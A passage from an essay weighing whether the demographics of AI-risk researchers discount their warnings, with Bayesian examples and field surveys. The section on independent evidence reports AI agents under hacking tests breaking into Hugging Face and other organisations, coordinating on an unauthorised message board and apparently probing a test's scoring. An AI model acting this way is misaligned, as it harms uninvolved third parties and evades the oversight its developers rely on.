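or about 9.5 per cent. To see why, imagine 1,000 worlds like hers. The danger is real in 50, and the experts warn in 40 of those. It is unreal in 950, and they warn in 380 of those. She is therefore in one of 420 worlds with a warning, and in 40 of them the danger is real.

Next, a critic persuades her that the experts' social position would make them speak up equally often whether or not the danger was real. The warning is then no evidence for or against the danger, so her estimate returns to 5 per cent. If she thinks the critic is only partly right, her estimate will fall between 5 per cent and the figure she reached after hearing the warning.

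| What she believes about the experts | Chance they warn if the danger is real | Chance they warn if it is not | Her estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are fairly good judges | 0.8 | 0.4 | 9.5% |
| Privilege makes false alarms more common | 0.8 | 0.6 | 6.6% |
| Privilege fully explains the warning | 0.4 | 0.4 | 5% |
| They tend to get it backwards | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.6% |

The warning counts against the danger only in the last row. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, calls the people in that row "anti-reliable" and thinks they are rare. Someone who consults a toy fortune-telling ball is unreliable, but the ball gives the right answer about half the time. A teenager determined to believe the opposite of whatever his parents believe comes closer to being anti-reliable. Nobody has shown that affluent technologists resemble the teenager, so their privilege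 can't be evidence that the danger is unreal.

Klement also explains why the critics aren't always committing a fallacy. People often argue that so many distinguished scientists fear extinction that their fear must have some basis. This argument works only if the best explanation for their fear is that they have noticed a real danger. A critic may fairly offer a rival explanation, including a social one, and the argument fails if that explanation is better.

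The example also leaves out two complications that favour the critics. If the woman got her initial 5 per cent from a magazine article about Hinton and Bengio, debunking their testimony should lower that figure too. Many warnings may also be weaker evidence than their number suggests. If a second expert with the same record examined the question independently and also warned, her estimate would rise to about 17 per cent. If he was only repeating what the first had told him, it would stay at 9.5 per cent. The 350 people who first signed the extinction statement were not 350 independent judges, since many had read the same books and worked in the same laboratories. This lack of independence is a better reason for caution about a narrow field than the wealth of its members.

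### The sceptics have origins too

Kahane notes that debunking arguments can work against both sides of a dispute. In *Facing AI extinction*, an April 2023 article for *New Scientist*, the AI researcher David Krueger used one against his sceptical colleagues. He had once assumed that AI researchers must have good reasons for not worrying about extinction, but after ten years in the field he concluded that the main reasons were cultural and historical. Several rounds of hype had ended in disappointment, so by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. When outsiders raised the question, researchers called it science fiction, often without knowing the arguments.

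His evidence is his own experience, which is about as strong as Cegłowski's impressions of Silicon Valley. Other people also have motives to doubt the danger. An engineer may not want to believe that the work he loves could kill people, and an executive who dismisses the danger avoids regulation. A scholar whose reputation rests on studies of biased software has a stake in the view that biased software is the main problem. The people who warn of catastrophe have financial interests too, which complicates matters.

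People also seem to apply such explanations unevenly. *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* reports experiments on how people react to scientific explanations of beliefs. When an explanation appealed to abnormal functioning, people became more sceptical of it if it concerned their own beliefs and less sceptical if it concerned beliefs they opposed. Readers who accept Whittaker's explanation of Hinton but resent Krueger's explanation of the sceptics have reason to suspect themselves of the same bias, as do readers with the opposite reactions.

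The symmetry isn't perfect, because one side's bias may be stronger than the other's. Srinivasan is also more troubled when powerful people claim to see further than others in order to justify ruling them than when Black women say their subjugation lets them see things about society that others miss. The Black women's claim is the central idea of standpoint epistemology, and it could give the critics an advantage on questions about how institutions treat people. On superintelligence, the woman in the example is still at 5 per cent after considering both sides' biographies, and she needs evidence about machines to change her estimate.

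### Evidence that doesn't depend on the warners

Little evidence of this kind existed when Crawford wrote in 2016. There was more by the autumn of 2026, because AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into real organisations' computers without permission. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills attacked Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and reported the following month that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests its staff had set up wrongly. Anadolu Agency reported that these tests went back to April.

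Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it announced the break-in, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents probably were. The announcement was therefore not an expression of wealthy people's fear of superior machines. The later accounts came largely from AI companies and from METR, which belongs to the AI safety world, so they are not completely independent of the people who warn about AI catastrophe. But they concern events that left records on other people's computers.

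The Hugging Face case fits one step of the argument for danger quite well. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's scoring worked. If so, agents with a narrow task did something their makers had not wanted, to people who had nothing to do with the task, because it was useful, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. Karnofsky's critics might also have assumed that copies of an AI would not work together without instructions, and the messages between agents weaken that assumption.

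These incidents fall far short of a catastrophe. Companies had set the agents up to hack, though not to hack these targets. Nobody is known to have died, and OpenAI contained its agents. The incidents don't show that an AI would deliberately seek power over people, or that it could keep power if people fought back. They also fit a more ordinary explanation, that careless companies ran dangerous software with poor safeguards. Critics such as Lazar have warned about such companies for years.

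The woman in the example should therefore raise her estimate only a little. Suppose she thinks such incidents had a 0.9 chance of happening by now if the danger is real and a 0.6 chance if AI is merely powerful and badly managed. Her estimate then rises from 5 per cent to about 7 per cent. This is a smaller rise than the original warning gave her, but she can keep it even if she thinks privilege explains everything Hinton has said. Someone who chose different probabilities would raise the estimate more, or hardly at all, and the two could argue about break-ins and safeguards instead of each other's backgrounds.

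Krueger points out that no safe experiment can show for certain whether an AI system would kill everyone. The evidence will therefore always be indirect, like small earthquakes near a volcano. The philosopher Maarten Boudry notes that the Nazis campaigned against smoking, but nobody now needs to trust a Nazi to know that smoking is harmful, because the independent evidence is overwhelming. The evidence for fears about AI is far weaker, and until it is comparably strong, the reliability of the people who voice those fears will matter to everyone who can't judge the evidence directly.

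### The critics' rejoinder

Many critics would say that this misses their point, which is about who decides which dangers governments and newspapers discuss. A warning can be true even if the wrong people control that discussion. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, made this kind of complaint in their reply to the pause letter.

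Srinivasan argues that many famous critics who traced the history of an idea, including Foucault and, on her reading, Nietzsche, cared less about whether it was true than about what it did and whose power it strengthened. She defends the historian Samuel Moyn, who argues that talk of human rights helped to justify Western intervention while inequality grew. The philosopher John Tasioulas objects that Moyn confuses human rights with the flawed ways in which people pursue them. Srinivasan replies that Moyn is explaining why the idea has been so successful, which is partly because it is useful to the powerful. A critic could similarly say that the danger of extinction from AI may be real, and that it may also have become a respectable topic because the heads of AI companies can discuss it without giving anything up.

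A 2023 editorial in *Nature* complained that fear of doomsday let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about AI and its regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* replies that the one-sentence statement on AI extinction risk was also signed by academics, politicians and philanthropists who did not share the executives' interests. That is true, but signing the statement gives a person much less influence over policy than running OpenAI does.

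The rejoinder that the wrong people are setting the agenda is a good one, but it gives up the claim that their warning should be discounted. Critics who make it no longer have a reason to think the warning is false, and they have to say what a more representative group should do about it. If the danger is real, that group would also need to put it on the agenda, though it might treat it quite differently. Krueger thinks many people might accept a 1 in 100 risk that their system would escape and kill everyone, if it would otherwise bring them enormous wealth and power. A few people would get the gains and everyone would share the risk, so the critics' question of who decides is most pressing if the warning is right.

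## The view that the field is narrow and the danger may still be real

Some people agree that a small and unrepresentative group has set the agenda, and ask who decides what to do about AI, but still take the danger of catastrophe seriously. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that AI research is dominated by English-speaking men and so tends to neglect problems that matter in India and other non-Western countries. It also warns against waiting for proof of disaster. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown safely nine times, which made it easier to neglect the warnings before its fatal tenth launch in 1986.

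### Cremer and Kemp's criticism from inside the field

Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they call the study of global catastrophe vital but think researchers are going about it badly.

They blame what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three uncommon beliefs. Transhumanists see value in exploring ways of living beyond human biology, perhaps as digital minds. Total utilitarians want the universe to contain as much well-being as possible, whoever enjoys it. Strong longtermists think the best choice now is often the one with the best effects on the far future. These beliefs shaped the field's founding definition of its subject. Bostrom defines existential catastrophe to include humanity never reaching "technological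 maturity", roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that are feasible. A billion years of sustainable and fair living without much new technology would therefore belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

Cremer and Kemp have only indirect evidence that these beliefs are rare. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90 per cent of respondents were men. Neither survey covered people who work on AI risk specifically. Cremer and Kemp concede that a view can be unrepresentative and still be right, but they argue that because nobody knows which moral view is right, it is reckless to rely on a rare one when everyone's future is at stake.

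They accept that extinction is bad according to most moral views. Their criticism therefore does little to weaken the fear that AI will kill everyone now alive. Häggström prefers to stress this fear, and a person can hold it without any of the three beliefs.

The charge has more force against the field's policy advice. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six and named AI as the biggest contributor. Cremer and Kemp complain that he recommended research on making advanced AI safe rather than slowing AI down, though he acknowledged that slowing it could help. The same field is often willing to stop dangerous biological research, so they suspect it treats AI differently because AI is central to the techno-utopian future. Bostrom has described a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones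 so that the authorities can stop anyone about to destroy civilisation. He proposed it for a world in which some invention would otherwise bring ruin, but he did so in a policy journal, and Cremer and Kemp fear that an autocrat could use the idea. They point out that fear of nuclear war helped give American presidents the power to order a launch alone.

They recommend separating the science of how a catastrophe might happen from the ethics of which futures are worth having. They also want researchers to state their assumptions and to learn from climate science, which considers who is exposed to a hazard, how vulnerable they are and what harm the response might do. Above all, they want the field to recruit people with different values and to put its policy proposals to citizens' assemblies.

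They expect better answers from this mainly because Lu Hong and Scott Page showed mathematically that a diverse group of problem-solvers can beat a group of individually better ones. But that result assumes that the group can recognise a better answer once somebody finds it, and with extinction nobody can check. Their evidence that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war is more persuasive. They add that citizens are often more cautious than their governments, and that some people think the public is far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. If so, a citizens' assembly on AI might demand stronger measures than the affluent men did.

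### A catastrophe that builds up

In July 2023 Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson published an editorial in *Science* called "AI Safety on Whose Terms?" Lazar had co-written a critical reply to the extinction statement, and Nelson had been acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, they rejected a narrow technical approach and called for a sociotechnical one, which studies an AI system together with the society around it. According to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, they complained that technical work can't settle how to hold companies accountable or govern the technology. For example, a company could learn to make a model obey every instruction and still face no penalty for giving it harmful instructions.

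That November, Lazar helped bring safety researchers together with fairness and accountability researchers for a workshop at Stanford (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of the hosts, noted that much safety work leaves out community advocacy groups, and that it was still unclear what role they should play.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that present harms could add up to an existential catastrophe. She calls the usual scenario, in which a superintelligence suddenly ruins humanity, a decisive risk. An accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change builds up similarly, through emissions that each seem trivial.

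In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake recordings have made it hard to believe anything, governments watch everyone, and criminals break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents, a blackout that a healthier society might have survived. Markets crash, rumours set people against one another, governments can't cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

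An accumulative catastrophe doesn't require superintelligence, so Chollet's doubts about runaway self-improvement don't apply to it. Kasirzadeh also recommends different precautions against it. She wants many bodies to watch different parts of society and share what they find, as financial regulators do, whereas for decisive risks she recommends central control of the most advanced AI, much like the controls on nuclear weapons.

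Historians could object that societies have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the world is now far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains why a collapse would spread but not why it would be permanent, and the world recovered from the pandemic's economic shock within a few years. She sees no reason to think an accumulative catastrophe less plausible than a decisive one, but she doesn't estimate the probability of either. Her argument is more convincing for a very large disaster than for an existential one. Many critics would also dislike her reason for giving weight to present harms. A wrongful arrest would count in her argument because it erodes trust in institutions, even though it matters to the man in jail regardless of that effect.

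### How a narrow group shapes an agenda

Even if the danger is real, researchers still have many choices about how to study it, including which scenarios to examine. Cremer and Kemp say that researchers favour hazards for which they can tell a complete story of how everyone dies. Silva and Oduro report that AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out when a company must add safeguards, focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most contain no trigger for racial discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover some kinds of discriminatory harm. Governments can reinforce this focus through hiring. The Edinburgh Futures Institute observed that Britain sought technical experts when it set up its Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023.

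Researchers also choose which values an AI must follow to count as "aligned" with human wishes. Suppose a teenager asks an AI model whether to leave her family's religion. Its developers may think a good answer helps her decide for herself, while her parents may think it sends her to them. Either group could train the model successfully and call the result aligned.

Someone also has to decide how large a loss must be to count as catastrophic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. Its threshold for a catastrophe was, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. If AI halved the income of 100 million people who live on $2 a day, they would lose $36.5 billion a year, far below the financial threshold. A one per cent fall in American share prices would exceed it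 several times over. The scale also covered deaths and damage to institutions, so the experts could still have rated the loss of income as catastrophic on other grounds. But it would not qualify on the dollar figure alone, and people living on $2 a day would probably not have chosen that figure.

The group's outlook also affects which remedies it considers, but Cremer and Kemp's criticism on this point is now partly out of date. Just over a year after their paper, the Future of Life Institute, which belongs to the same field, published its pause letter. The field was still unrepresentative then, so a narrow group can consider a wider range of remedies without changing its membership much.

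An invented case shows how the choice of who assesses a risk can affect how it is defined and tested. A city buys an AI system that decides which districts lose power during shortages. The engineers who built it define loss of control as the system disobeying its operators. They order it to shut down 10,000 times in simulation, and it complies every time, so they consider it safe. A group of residents, including a hospital nurse and a retired grid operator, defines loss of control as the city being unable to run the grid without the system. They ask for the system to be turned off for a week. By the second day, the hospital is on emergency generators because the city has dismissed the staff who knew how to share out power by hand.

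| | The engineers | The residents |
|---|---|---|
| What losing control means | The system disobeys | The city can't manage without the system |
| Test | Order it to shut down | Leave it off for a week |
| Result | Pass | Fail |
| Remedy | Better training and monitoring | Trained staff, manual controls and a second supplier |

The residents' test is also relevant to the engineers' fear. If a later version of the system did resist its operators, the city would be in far more danger because turning it off would do too much harm. The engineers made no mistake in their test, but they left out a question that people who depend on the hospital would probably ask.

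### Objections from both sides

A safety researcher can answer that technical questions have the same answer whoever asks them. If one team tests whether a system obeys a shutdown order, a more varied team running the same test would get the same result. This is correct and a good reason not to discount a finding because of who made it. But it doesn't settle which tests to run or how reliable the system needs to be.

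Others in the field object to putting every kind of harm under one heading. Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, that preventing extinction and making bank lending fair are different problems and so need different names. He suspected that people who study bias wanted to broaden the term in order to kill efforts to prevent extinction. Nelson replied that safety work had always covered a broad range of harms and that others were trying to narrow it. Yudkowsky has no evidence for the motive he suggests, but his point about names is sensible, and Cremer and Kemp also want researchers to separate questions that the field has run together. Researchers could use different names and still ask nurses about hospitals.

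Another remedy would leave the field's membership unchanged. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) discusses an ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who found a close-knit safety community that relied heavily on trust and reputation. The paper proposes rules requiring researchers to publish their materials and let outsiders verify their claims. Such rules would help catch wrong answers but would do less to reveal missing questions, since an outsider can check the engineers' 10,000 shutdowns without considering what happens to the hospital.

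Some critics of AI safety object that taking part in the field would only lend legitimacy to a mistaken agenda. In November 2023 Vice-President Kamala Harris said that AI policy must address threats to vulnerable people as well as to humanity as a whole. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, complained that her speech nevertheless tied policy to the idea of "safe AI". Nelson told Albergotti that the same speech showed the American approach was broad. Chen was policy director of Data & Society, which recommended the editorial by Lazar and Nelson, so people who work together can disagree about this.

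Silva and Oduro warn that naming anti-Blackness is not the same as addressing it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) gives a reason to expect token consultation. It argues that talk of artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, makes it harder for communities to help set research goals, and that experts from other fields often get to contribute only narrow advice. The objection that consultation will be token is strong when participants can comment on a project but can't stop it. It is weaker against the kind of citizens' assembly Cremer and Kemp want, which could reject a proposal. The critics' alternative of staying out also leaves the engineers' definition of control in place.

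### Whether wider participation changes the assessment

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is thin. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) predicts that a more inclusive field would bring fresh perspectives to existential risk, but only as a hope. Saeri and colleagues' experts did list a broader range of catastrophes than the companies' frameworks cover. Even assuming practical safeguards, the experts gave each of five risks more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes by late 2030. The frameworks include two of these, dangerous capabilities and weapons or cyberattacks, but not environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, or the concentration of power.

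This doesn't show that a varied panel caused the difference. A narrower group using the same scale might have produced the same list, because the scale covered many kinds of harm and set a financial threshold that a large economy can easily cross. The panel was international but consisted entirely of AI experts, so it can't show how other people would rate the same risks.

*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) used AI agents to play participants such as policy makers, and found that the most novel risks came from agents that linked different communities. One agent playing a policy maker, for instance, pointed out that a system might fail to recognise a crisis or to alert someone who could help. Real policy makers might have said something else, so the result shows at most that the method can generate ideas.

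*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 60 per cent of those who had known little about the subject before a discussion at Harvard rated the risk higher afterwards, and none rated it lower. The only self-described experts who changed their rating lowered it. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more open to the idea than most, and a change of opinion after one discussion doesn't show how large the risk is. Still, the newcomers' reaction doesn't support the expectation that outsiders who hear the arguments will find the fear less convincing than insiders do.

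## Who works on catastrophic AI risk

Cremer and Kemp relied on indirect evidence when they called the field unrepresentative. More direct figures now support part of the claim about who makes up the field. Most people in AI safety are men, and most seem to work in North America or Europe. There is little evidence on race and almost none on wealth.

### Safety researchers

The field is small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that in 2025 it had the equivalent of about 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 full-time staff in non-technical work such as policy, up from a total of about 400 in 2022. The estimate is probably a little low, because it starts from a list of known organisations and readers have since named some that it misses.

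Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, describe about 125 people who work on the technical side of AI risk. The three work at AE Studio, a company that researches how to align AI with human wishes. They posted a questionnaire on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, and promised to donate $40 for each eligible respondent. The respondents worked at about two dozen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and 18 per cent helped to lead one. Most were under 30. Men made up 84 per cent and women roughly 9 per cent, and the rest gave another answer or none. About 55 per cent called themselves progressive to some extent, and only four people called themselves conservative. The write-up has no breakdown by race or country.

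One reader who gave up on the questionnaire suspected that the people who finished it were mostly junior and had time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80 per cent of respondents had funding for their work and about three quarters had done it for more than a year. That answers the suspicion about beginners, but the respondents may still differ from researchers who never saw the post or ignored it.

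Berg and colleagues also found that men and women disagreed about the aims of the work and whether it requires an engineering background. Women were less supportive of controlling AI systems and more supportive of coexisting with them. Cremer and Kemp would expect a difference like this to affect a field's agenda. But the survey included only about a dozen women, so the difference is suggestive at most.

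People trying to enter the field are a more mixed group. MATS is a fellowship that places about 120 people at a time with experienced safety researchers. *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, part of an unsigned 2026 analysis of MATS applications, counts 918 men, 430 women and 25 non-binary people among applicants for summer 2026. Women made up 31 per cent of these applicants, up from 24 per cent three cohorts earlier. The programme had 4.6 male applicants for every woman in winter 2023–24 and 2.1 in summer 2026.

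Men outnumber women at MATS because more men apply. Over the four cohorts, 194 of 2,376 men and 77 of 989 women met the mentors' standard, about 8 per cent of each. These figures leave out many applicants. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, but only 1,373 both finished the application and gave a gender. MATS also collected data on race, but most groups are small and many applicants to one cohort didn't answer, so it is hard to tell whether some groups fare better than others.

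MATS (2026) also found that references from AI safety organisations predicted selection better than any other type, and it recommends pointing them out to reviewers. This may be a good way to find people who can do the work, but it also favours applicants who already know somebody in the field, which may slow any change in who gets in.

The gender balance also varies with seniority and type of work. In winter 2023–24, MATS had four men for every woman among its fellows and twelve for every woman among its mentors. Among the 719 applicants to the next two rounds who gave both their gender and their research interests, interest in interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) leaned most towards men, and interest in governance leaned most towards women. A survey of technical researchers, like the one on LessWrong, will therefore probably find a higher share of men than a survey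 that includes the 500 people in non-technical work.

The most recent source on geography is *Studying People to Study AI*, by Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026). They surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or AI ethics, most of whom they found through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Of the 93, 47.3 per cent worked in North America and 44.1 per cent in Europe, and the other eight people worked elsewhere. The researchers asked where people worked, so the figures don't show how many had moved there from somewhere else. About 71 per cent were at universities and only 7.5 per cent at companies. The survey did not cover gender, race, age or income.

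### Effective altruists

When critics describe the people who worry about AI, they often have effective altruists in mind. Dylan Matthews found the movement very white and very male in 2015, and it still was in 2024, when the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,078 effective altruists. Men made up 68.8 per cent of respondents and women 26.3 per cent. Three quarters were white, 10.3 per cent were Asian, and the median age was 31. Almost 30 per cent of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25.

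The movement's make-up has changed a little. The share of men was 75.9 per cent in 2014, and the share of white people was 81.5 per cent in 2020. But the number of people who answered the question about gender fell from 3,245 in 2022 to 1,916 in 2024, so some of the recent change may reflect who stopped answering. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that nobody knows the make-up of the whole movement, and it suspects that less committed members are less likely to respond. Only 47 per cent of the local group organisers in an earlier survey were white, because many of the groups are in countries where most people aren't.

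Effective altruists also don't represent the people who work on catastrophic risk well. AE Studio surveyed about 250 of them, along with alignment researchers, and the effective altruists rated global health and farmed animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk. They had expected other effective altruists to put AI first, so even members overestimate how much the movement focuses on AI.

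### Machine learning as a whole

Many groups of computer scientists are mostly male, so these figures need a point of comparison. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey of researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Of the 502 whose gender it lists, 85.3 per cent were men and 10.4 per cent women. About three in five of the sample were aged 26 to 35. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) covers a broader group, mostly academics in language processing, machine learning and neuroscience. About 66 per cent of that group were men and 25 per cent women.

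| Group | Who is in the count | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers, 2024 | About 125 people who answered a forum post | 84% | About 9% |
| MATS applicants, summer 2026 | 1,373 people who finished an application and gave a gender | 67% | 31% |
| Effective altruists, 2024 | 1,916 people who answered the question about gender | 69% | 26% |
| AI researchers in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* | 502 people who had published at leading venues | 85% | 10% |
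| Researchers in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* | Mostly academics, from several fields | 66% | 25% |

*Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the think tank Interface that women make up around 22 per cent of the AI field. Saudi Arabia has the highest share of any country of women among AI inventors and authors, at 32.3 per cent, according to Stanford AI Index figures reported by SceneNow (2026).

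How unusual the gender ratio in AI safety looks depends on the benchmark. Berg and colleagues found about nine men for every woman in alignment research. If Interface is right, AI as a whole has about 3.5 men for every woman, which would make a man in AI roughly two and a half times as likely as a woman to do alignment research. But among the researchers who had published at leading venues, there were 8.2 men for every woman, and by that benchmark a man would be only slightly more likely than a woman to do it. The share of men among MATS applicants is lower than in either benchmark, though some applicants want to work on policy and may never have worked in machine learning.

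The gender balance in AI safety looks much like that in the rest of AI research, though its senior technical staff may be somewhat more male. A better test would compare safety researchers with other AI researchers of the same age and seniority, but nobody seems to have done this.

Self-selection can easily produce a bigger gap than any of these. The sample in *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* was 60.55 per cent women, nearly three times Interface's estimate for the field. The survey was about inequality at work in the AI community, and women may have been more willing to spend time on it. A survey posted on LessWrong may be skewed toward men, because it reaches only the site's readers.

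AI safety may differ more from the rest of computing in where its people work. *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (2026) compared language-processing researchers by topic. About 73 per cent of those working on topics such as machine translation and speech recognition were at institutions in Europe or North America, and 26.5 per cent were in Asia. For bias, fairness and ethics, the shares were 87 and 10 per cent. Bo and colleagues' figure of 91 per cent in Europe or North America for safety and ethics together is close to that of the second group. Research on bias therefore appears to be about as Western as research on catastrophe, and both appear more Western than work on the technology they study. Bias and fairness research does have more women, at 30 to 40 per cent. Africa accounts for less than 1 per cent of researchers on either set of topics.

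The comparison is rougher for race. More than a quarter of the researchers on the other language topics work in Asia, and many AI researchers in the West were born there, so machine learning as a whole is almost certainly less white than effective altruism. Whether it is also less white than AI safety is unknown, because safety researchers and effective altruists are not the same group. It is reasonable to guess that safety researchers are mostly white, since their field is based mainly in Europe and North America.

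### Income and class

The claim that these people are wealthy has the least evidence of any part of the charge. The published results of the alignment survey and the MATS analysis don't include income, savings or family background, and Bo and colleagues did not ask about them. Rethink Priorities' demographic results for 2024 don't cover income either. One reader asked for income data, pointing out that the movement encourages large donations and risky career choices, which mean something different to a person with no money to fall back on. The surveyors agreed that income would be an interesting question to add.

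The indirect evidence is mixed. Elite universities take a disproportionate share of their students from rich families, and staff at the leading AI companies earn very high salaries. But most of the alignment researchers were under 30, and 29 per cent of Bo and colleagues' sample were students. People who say they work on AI safety may include both doctoral students on stipends and rich heads of AI companies. Critics are right that Musk and Altman are rich, but nobody has checked whether such wealth is typical of the field.

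The word "privilege" also fits in a weaker sense. By world standards, almost anyone with a graduate degree and a research job in North America or Europe is affluent. That includes most people in AI safety and most of the scholars who criticise them.

### Replies that point to particular people

Some defenders of the warnings reply that the fear is older than the technology industry. In a 1951 talk, Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote in *Science* that if we use machines that act too fast for people to interfere, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into them is the one we really want. Neither man was promoting an AI company. Wiener had publicly refused to help the military with guided missiles,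 and Turing was himself vulnerable, since a British court convicted him in 1952 for a homosexual relationship.

Like Scott Alexander's answer to Chiang, this reply weakens the idea that the fear came from Silicon Valley. It does little to answer the claim about who makes up the field, since Turing and Wiener were both white men with secure academic posts. Two examples from the 1950s and 1960s also aren't evidence of who works in the field now.

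Others point to prominent women and people of colour. Beth Barnes founded METR, Katja Grace runs surveys that ask AI researchers about the risk of extinction, Victoria Krakovna co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Marian Croak signed the extinction statement. Silva did most of the work for her paper with Oduro on a fellowship at Black in AI Safety & Ethics, an organisation whose name includes both fields.

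These examples refute the claim that only white men worry about AI catastrophe, but not a claim about proportions. If the field had 1,100 people and only 9 per cent were women, the share in the LessWrong survey, it would still have about 100 women, more than enough to supply a dozen famous names. A list of prominent women shows their share of the field's prominent people only if it also gives the number of prominent men.

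Critics are mistaken when they treat the field's lopsided makeup as proof of why its members worry. A field that recruits from machine learning will be mostly male whatever its members believe, just as most pilots who report a strange engine noise are men because most pilots are men.

Even if the field proved much whiter, richer or more male than machine learning, there would be several possible explanations. Effective altruists recruited heavily at Oxford, Cambridge and Harvard, so students there were more likely to hear the argument for AI risk than students in Lagos or Manila. They may have found it persuasive because it flattered people like them or because it was a good argument, and the field's demographics would be the same in both cases.

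## What moves the people who warn

Comparing the field's make-up with that of computing doesn't show why its members are afraid, so testing the cause claim requires looking at their motives. Critics have suggested that wealthy donors fund the worry, that a shared ideology produces it, that warnings advertise AI companies' products, and that those companies want rules that hold back competitors. Some of these explanations conflict with Crawford's. Crawford and Whittaker thought that rich men really do fear superintelligence, but an executive who warns of catastrophe to sell software needn't be afraid.

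### Donors

Timnit Gebru made the argument about money in her Wired article *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022). She named billionaires who had committed large sums to preventing an AI apocalypse, including Musk, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange had just gone bankrupt. She wrote that men like these had supplied most of the $704 million Anthropic had raised. Effective altruists paid for student groups at elite universities, and Bankman-Fried's charity sponsored a conference workshop on AI safety that offered $100,000 in prizes for the best papers, a sum Gebru had never seen in any academic discipline.

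Donors can enlarge a field without anyone lying. A donor pays people who already agree with him, they teach others, and students notice that the subject offers jobs. Outsiders may then take the field's size as a sign of strong evidence. If a billionaire whose daughter has a rare disease pays fifty scientists to study it, the disease may get more money than the number of patients warrants, but the scientists may still be right about it. Donor influence explains how many people work on AI catastrophe better than it explains why any one of them believes in it.

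Funding would distort beliefs more directly if researchers expected to lose it for reassuring findings. A 2023 contest is evidence that they need not expect this. Open Philanthropy, which gives away much of Moskovitz's fortune, offered prizes for essays that might change its mind about AI risk. Most of the winners argued for less worry, and one estimated a less than 1 per cent chance that an AI would by default learn to fake good behaviour in training. But a contest is a small part of a donor's work, and a researcher who needs a five-year grant may pay more attention to who received previous grants.

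Tallinn can't have started worrying about AI to protect his shares in Anthropic, because he helped to found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, nine years before Anthropic existed.

### The TESCREAL ideologies

In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres traced the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a group of overlapping movements that they call TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians hoped that technology would abolish ageing and most other human limits. Singularitarians want to bring about the singularity and make it go well, and cosmists look forward to spreading through space and merging with machines. Rationalists, the community around Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong, try to improve their own reasoning.

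The pair began using the acronym for convenience. At an event recorded in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they explained that the same names kept turning up in several of these movements and that listing every connection had become unmanageable. Bostrom, for example, helped found longtermism, and his institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

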